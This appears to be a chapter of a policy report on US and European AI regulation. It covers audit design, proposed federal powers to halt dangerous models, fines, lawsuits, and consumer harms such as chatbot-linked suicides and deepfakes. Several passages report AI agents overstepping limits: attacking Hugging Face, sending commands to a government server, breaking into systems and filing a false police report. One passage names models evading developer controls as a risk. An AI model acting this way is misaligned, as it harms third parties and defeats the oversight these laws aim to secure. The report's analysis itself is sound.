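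Changing who pays auditors seems to make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly assigned some factories to a new system of pollution audits. Factories had previously chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far simpler than judging an AI model's safeguards.

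Illinois could copy much of this design cheaply. It already plans to charge large developers regulatory fees, and could use that money to pay auditors it assigns itself. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified people. If only a handful of firms understand frontier models, random assignment will keep choosing the same ones, and many of their staff will have worked for a developer or hope to. One person who co-wrote the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI.

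A more ambitious remedy is to put examiners inside the companies permanently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. A resident examiner could have asked in June why an OpenAI agent was sending commands to an Australian government server, long before a yearly auditor arrived. But permanent examiners can become too friendly with the staff they oversee, so bank regulators rotate theirs. Examiners at AI companies would also have access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so the government would have to protect their computers as carefully as the developers protect the model weights.

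## Stopping a dangerous model and penalising a breach

An audit or incident report may show that a model is too dangerous to keep running, but someone needs the legal power to stop it. The United States has no law written for that purpose. When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026, it used export controls, which may not cover the ordinary use of a chatbot.

Anyone drafting a better power to stop a dangerous model has to decide who gives the order, what evidence that person needs, how serious and how imminent the danger must be, how the developer can appeal, and how long the order lasts. Attackers may use the model or copy its weights during a slow process, and officials can use a loosely defined power against a company they dislike.

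### Three proposals and their progress in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. LawAI, a legal research group, had said Congress should not pass the earlier draft as written, though it thought a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers would be an excellent first step. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and in September it was pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

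In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating their own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they have not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe. By October, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups had objected because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

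Anthropic wrote the third proposal and gave it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarised the draft's main test for blocking a model. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Politico did not report that any member of Congress planned to introduce the draft, and Anthropic has since promised changes.

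The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress.

### Who gives the order, and on what evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. A final order requires a written statement of the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such dangers, staff must apply them to the model and attach the results.

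In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate, but has to explain why in writing.

Some of the evidence would come from inside the companies. The bill requires the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety work continuously. If the assessors conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

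Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to block a model. Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

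Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, counted from the end of their assessment, so an evaluator who discovered the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment might have no duty to report it until the assessment ended.

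The Secretary could act within hours and call on CAISI's testers. A judge has no technical staff and would need time to hear both sides, but is harder for a president to influence. The Senate negotiators seem to favour letting the government act first and the company sue afterwards, though in September they were still discussing how much power the government should have.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead give the decision to Homeland Security. The department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models.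 That requirement would be useful under any of the proposals, because an order to stop a model only works if the company can reliably carry it out.

### How large and how close the danger must be

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the danger must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures.

Both also limit which causes count. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act lists more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It also covers help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. This includes a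 case that California's definition leaves out, in which criminals use a model only to write code.

A developer might argue that the phrase "not publicly available" excludes the help its model gives, because people can already download an open-weight model that gives the same help. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June. If a court accepted such an argument, Commerce would lose its power over a closed model's hacking ability once open models caught up, which currently takes months.

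The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", without specifying a number of days. Read literally, this definition doesn't require the harm itself to be close. If criminals could already use a model to build a weapon, the risk is present today, even if building the weapon would take them six months. Anthropic's draft requires the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent, which a judge might reasonably take to mean harm within days or weeks.

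*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, points out that under the bill, officials would learn of many more dangers than they could act on. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was harmed. The Secretary could use the emergency power only if a much larger disaster was in prospect.

### How a developer appeals and when an order ends

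If the Secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March, the developer has ten days, until 11 March, to ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The department must show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The provisional order expires within 45 days, by 15 April. By then the Secretary must issue a final order or let the model return. A final order lasts 90 days, until 14 July at the latest. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary but must make a new finding each time. A developer that has fixed the problem can ask for the order to end early and must get an answer within 14 days.

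The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. This standard is much easier for the government to meet than the one in Anthropic's draft, where the judge would decide afresh whether the danger was real.

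Courts scrutinise a provisional order even less. They cannot review it until a final order follows, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary imposed a provisional order and let it expire, no judge would examine the evidence. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
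|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | The government; details under discussion | Federal judge, on a petition from Commerce |
| Evidence | Preliminary judgement for a provisional order; written finding for a final one | Not published | Commerce's own case, which the judge assesses without deference |
| Size of danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No figure published | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
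| How close | "Present or impending" risk | Not published | Foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then court review of a final order | Federal court | The developer can contest the petition in court |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not published | No limit reported |

A FRONTIER order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. It does not bind someone who has already downloaded the weights and is acting alone, so an order on an open-weight model has to come before release to prevent such use.

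### A model that threatens hospitals with $400 million in losses

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test a new model a week before its launch and find that it can break into the records systems that many hospitals use, and that its safeguards are easy to get round. Analysts expect criminals to use it against 40 hospitals within a month, costing each hospital about $10 million, or $400 million in all.

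This danger would cause $400 million in damage, which is $600 million short of the $1 billion test in Anthropic's draft. It also falls short of the FRONTIER Act's test, which counts only the damage from "a single incident". If the criminals attack each hospital separately, the largest incident costs $10 million, and even a thousand such attacks would not meet the test. If they break in through one software supplier that all 40 hospitals share, the $400 million probably counts as a single incident, but it is less than half of what the test requires.

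The bill also counts only damage to property or loss of property. A hospital that cannot open its files has to cancel operations, pay staff overtime and send patients elsewhere. Much of the cost might be lost income and extra wages, which Commerce could have trouble classifying as property damage.

Officials would therefore have to rely on the test of deaths and injuries, which requires them to show a foreseeable risk that the attack would kill or seriously injure at least 51 people. Suppose the 40 hospitals have 200 inpatients each, or 8,000 in total, and that 2% of them, or 160 people, would normally die during their stay. To cause 51 extra deaths, the attack would have to raise the death rate by about a third. Twenty extra deaths and 31 patients left disabled by delayed treatment would also be enough.

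To make that case, officials would need advice from doctors as well as hackers. They would need to know how long the hospitals could work from paper records, whether intensive-care equipment depended on the same network, and how far ambulances would have to travel to the nearest unaffected hospital. They could compare the answers with what happened to patients in earlier attacks. The case would be stronger if the hospitals were all in one region, because diverted ambulances would have fewer places to go.

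Attacks on one hospital at a time would almost never meet the threshold. Each attack would have to kill or seriously injure 51 of a hospital's 200 inpatients, unless it also harmed people outside the hospital. The government's power could therefore depend more on whether the hospitals share a supplier than on how many of them are at risk.

Suppose the evidence is good but uncertain, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance that an attack through the shared supplier harms more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, but the harm need not be more likely than not. The Secretary could decide that one chance in ten was material and issue a provisional order that day. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge, and the developer could point out that hospitals wanted the same model to find their own weaknesses. The judge might still grant the order,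 but probably not before the planned launch unless the court moved very quickly.

The Senate draft could produce either result. A bill with no numerical threshold might let officials block the model based on the expected $400 million alone. But Stan reported that Cruz has described his work on the bill as dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, so attacks on hospital computers might not count, however large the losses. The duty of care would apply earlier, while the developer was designing the model, but whether it covered such attacks would depend on how the senators define a catastrophic risk.

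If the danger met none of the tests, officials could still ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or they might try an older law. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency power the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A $400 million danger is not catastrophic by the bill's definition, so this restriction on officials would not apply. Commerce could then be freer to try export controls against that danger than against a catastrophic one, though it would still face the same legal doubts as in June.

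### Whether the greater risk is a weak power or an abused one

Critics of Anthropic's draft think it would make a dangerous release harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, Calvin objects that it requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin believes this could leave the courts with less power than they have now.

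Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators, which need no licence, to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This would weaken the power to stop a model, because Commerce would often depend on those evaluators to find out about a danger.

Anthropic's critics also thought the company had changed its position. It had publicly argued for such a power in June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim thinks that Anthropic had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and was concerned with protecting itself when it wrote the draft.

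The company has reason to be concerned, because within five months the administration declared it a supply-chain risk and then forced two of its models offline through what Harvard Law Review called a secret letter sent without warning. An official who can stop a model on weak evidence can ruin one company's launch while its competitors keep selling. The threat alone might make a developer drop a lawsuit against the government.

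Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. But he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and he said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

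Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a court can weigh the costs and benefits of closing an unsafe factory, but some mistakes with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take the model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that lets the company go to court quickly. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats, but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

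The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same high threshold, so the threshold does not explain why critics prefer the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act keeps a model stopped until the developer wins its case, while Anthropic's draft lets the model run until the government wins. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better for a danger that could spread within hours.

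However, it gives the developer too little protection afterwards. A 45-day provisional order could use up almost half of closed models' 93-day lead over open-weight ones before any judge looked at the evidence. As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and bars a second provisional order on the same facts. But the Secretary has to publish only final orders, so the public might not learn the reasons for a provisional one. Letting a developer go to court within a week of a provisional order would deter much of the abuse that Anthropic fears, and the model would stay offline in the meantime.

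Congress could also lower the threshold for narrower orders. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels without stopping the whole model. In the hospital example, Commerce could require the developer to refuse hacking requests from everyone except vetted security staff for two weeks. That would barely affect most customers, so officials probably shouldn't need to predict 51 casualties before ordering it. The $1 billion test makes more sense for orders that take an entire model away from millions of people.

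Some evidence already suggests that the threshold is high. In mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny, Politico found that none of the summer's incidents involving AI agents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Because an emergency power is meant to prevent harm, officials would not have to wait for damage on that scale. But they would have struggled to convince a sceptical judge that these incidents were about to become catastrophes.

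### Fines for breaking the rules

A power to stop a model deals with the danger, but it does not punish a developer that hid a bad test result or reported an incident late. Legislators mostly rely on fines to punish such breaches.

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is always less than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.002%. California's SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation.

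A company might easily gain more than that by breaking the law. Suppose the $50 billion developer finds a fault that would delay a new model by a month, and that the model would raise its monthly revenue by 1%, or about $42 million. It could leave the fault out of its published risk assessment, launch on time and pay the maximum fine with more than $40 million to spare, even if the state was certain to catch it.

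A developer caught breaking the law may face more than a single fine. Officials may treat several false statements as separate violations, customers may leave, and investors may sue. A published finding that the developer lied about safety could do more damage than the fine. However, customers and investors can react only if they hear about the violation, and much of what developers report to the states is confidential.

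The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, a significant sum even for a leading developer. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how close to the maximum its fines will be.

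Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke the rules on safety frameworks, audits or incident reports would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. If the rules had required a report, one that was 29 days late could have led to a fine of $29 million. A daily fine gives a company a good reason to correct a mistake quickly, but does less to deter a false statement that the company corrects the next day.

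The penalty for disobeying an emergency order is ten times higher, at up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day. If one model brought in a tenth of that, or $13.7 million, the company could pay the fine, keep selling the model and still make a profit. The criminal penalties therefore matter more, since few executives would risk prison to keep a model online for six weeks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes that wilful violations would be crimes, and the bill allows up to ten years in prison for people who direct them. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order directly.

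Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the maximum at a share of revenue and adding a daily charge while the violation continues. A revenue-based maximum would stop the largest companies from treating the fine as a business expense. The law would also need a minimum, as the EU's has, because a well-funded start-up can spend billions training a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

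### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can use existing law to take an AI developer to court, as California did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

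SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for such a case, because the attack probably did not count as a critical safety incident under that law. Under older laws, which have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, California can argue that OpenAI should have expected agents trained to break into computers to try to break into a real one, and that the company did too little to contain them.

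OpenAI will probably dispute both points. It called the break-in a "warning shot", which suggests that it learned something from the attack, but the court will have to decide what the company should have known beforehand. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would attack together. California could answer that the company did not need to predict the exact method to know that agents with hacking skills needed secure containment.

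If California wins, every developer will know better what precautions the law requires, whether or not Congress passes the Senate's duty of care. But federal legislation could limit what the state's judges can order. The FRONTIER Act leaves in place general laws that do not single out AI developers. Anthropic's draft would preserve state liability law, according to Cimino, so California could still seek money. However, the ban on state courts suspending a model might prevent a judge from ordering OpenAI to stop using one.

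A contested lawsuit of this size can also take years, and OpenAI has released several new models since July. The court could order changes before the trial if the state showed an urgent need for them. Otherwise, its judgment will concern safeguards that the company has long since replaced.

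## The rules that already cover everyday consumer harms

The older, general laws that California can use against OpenAI also cover consumer harms, meaning harms to ordinary users or third parties in daily life. The four kinds that come up most often are harm to children and people in crisis, fraud, sexual deepfakes, and bad medical or financial advice.

### Children and people in crisis

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT for about three months. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of two legal groups representing his family, alleges that the chatbot, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Records like these can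 establish what the model wrote, but not whether he would have lived without it.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.8 million people now have such conversations each week.

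The share may have changed since then, and OpenAI warned that its estimate could change significantly. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of risk and used a system to flag conversations that matched them. As with the filters that look for attackers, even a small error rate matters when real cases are rare. If 1,000 people in every million really have such a conversation, a system that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms but gave no error rates. The true share could also be higher than 0.15%, because the system misses some people and others never put their plans into words.

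Even a perfect count would measure how many users need help, not how many the chatbot harmed. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so any service with a billion users will have many who were already in danger. ChatGPT may give one of them a helpline number that saves her life and another a reply that makes things worse, and both users count equally towards the 0.15%. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar people with and without the chatbot.

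OpenAI also tested the replies on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Using an automated system, it graded 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies as meeting the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.8 million people get a bad reply each week. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

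### Fraud and impersonation

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made imitations of real people.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of the almost $21 billion that victims reported losing that year. Actual losses from fraud involving AI could be much higher, because many victims never file a complaint and many others cannot tell that a voice or an email was AI-generated. But some of these frauds might have succeeded without AI.

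### Sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated from the sample that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

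The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. But even if only 1% of the images did, Grok would have made about 30,000 such images in less than two weeks.

### Medical and financial advice

In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what ChatGPT had told him.

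In a randomised trial of 1,298 British adults, published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether AI models help people make medical decisions. Each participant read about an imaginary patient and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a comparison group who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Participants using the models often left out important details or missed the right answer when the model gave it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, one of the models tested, and the trial did not measure whether poor decisions led to injuries.

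The evidence on financial advice comes mostly from spot checks. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. One question assumed that a person could put £25,000 a year into a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the error, so a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

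### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

Under product-liability law, a company may have to pay when a defect in its product injures someone. Families suing over a suicide after chatbot use typically argue that the chatbot's design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew about. A design claim might say, for example, that the chatbot kept a distressed teenager talking. Families must also show that the defect contributed to the death, which is often the hardest part because a suicide usually has several causes.

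Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for those claims and was not yet prepared to accept that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech.

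In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which has ties to the company, agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. ABC 17 News counted four others. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026). Because the companies settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. That was probably the most important result of the pressure on the company for other children.

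Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) covered seven new product-liability suits against OpenAI. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, including the Habib family's, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle questions the cases share, such as whether OpenAI designed GPT-4o defectively. Two of the newer plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived but say months of conversations with ChatGPT gave them psychosis. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

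Other plaintiffs are testing how far the same theories extend. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a Florida pastor who says the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

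A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concerns what a developer owes to people who never used its product. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the courts accept that argument, victims of misuse will find it much harder than injured users to recover money.

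### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the risks to children. People use these chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. The FTC's orders only gather information, so it would have to bring a separate case to punish anyone.

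The FTC's early AI cases mostly concerned false advertising. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 under an order the commission finalised in February 2025. But in December 2025 the commission cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy as a reason.

A 2024 rule lets the FTC seek refunds and penalties from people who pose as a business or a government agency, whether or not they use AI. The rule would cover a caller who used a cloned voice to pose as a bank employee, but not one who posed as the victim's grandson. The FTC proposed closing that gap in 2024.

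### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws in their own states and have become more aggressive. On 14 October 2026, eight of them (from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states use the same outside lawyers, and many of their claims resemble the ones states settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media. The new cases could end the same way, but a chatbot that writes its own replies may raise different legal questions from a site that shows users one another's posts.

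Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). A criminal case would be harder to win than a civil one because prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to undress people in photographs. He relied partly on California's unfair competition law, which lets officials act against almost any unlawful business practice. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again.

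Private groups can use the same law if they lost money or property because of the conduct. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five frontier developers under it, seeking court orders to change the companies' conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is mainly about AI agents that broke into computer systems or, in one case, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, courts will have applied a consumer law to the kind of loss of control that frontier laws were written to address.

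### Laws on chatbots and deepfakes

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. If users could mistake a chatbot for a person, its operator must tell them that it is AI. The operator must also have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

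Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Proving a violation is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a death, because the law states what the operator should have done. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will count how often operators referred users to crisis services, so, like OpenAI's estimate, they will measure users' need for help better than the harm chatbots cause.

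New York has had a narrower companion-chatbot law since November 2025. According to Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, other states followed with targeted laws while Congress stalled, and many of these laws addressed how chatbots treat children. Earlier, broader bills, such as those holding developers responsible for bias, had often failed because governors considered them too hard on the industry.

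The Take It Down Act, a federal law Trump signed in May 2025, already makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. The first conviction came in spring 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that don't. The act helps victims who find these images, but it doesn't require developers to prevent their models from generating them.

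### Online-safety rules in the EU and Britain

European regulators were quicker to open cases over Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Within days X said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Several countries were threatening or imposing bans at the time, so Ofcom's investigation was not the only pressure on X. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

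In November 2025, Ofcom also fined the operator of a "nudify" site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The act was written mainly for social networks and search engines, and a chatbot that talks to one user privately and does not search the web can fall outside it. The British government promised in February 2026 to close that gap. That same month, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became a crime in England and Wales, even if the creator never shares it.

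In the EU, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. In 2025 Italy's data-protection regulator fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, a larger fine than Ofcom's, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out. From 9 December 2026 the EU's new product-liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product, so a European family may not have to argue first about whether a chatbot is a product, as Garcia did. The rules also cover medically recognised psychological harm.

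### How a federal law could override the states

Many of the American laws described here are state laws, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar them from demanding more. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department has since joined xAI in challenging Colorado's. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the main debate moved back to Congress.

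The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of models. The exemption would probably have covered SB 243, which regulates how operators run chatbots, but probably not a state law requiring developers to remove sexual images of children from their training data.

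The draft would have removed some state rules that protect consumers. A document from Representative Trahan's office listed among these California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and part of its law on watermarks, the hidden marks that help people recognise AI-made images. The draft would also have turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling".

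The later proposals treat state law differently:

| Proposal | What it would override | What it would leave of state consumer protection |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | State laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Laws on use and deployment, probably including SB 243, and general consumer law |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Some state laws aimed at AI developers | General laws that do not single out AI developers, such as product liability and unfair competition |
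| Senate draft | State AI laws, with no text published | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state laws, in wording the company has promised to revise, and state courts' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Liability law |

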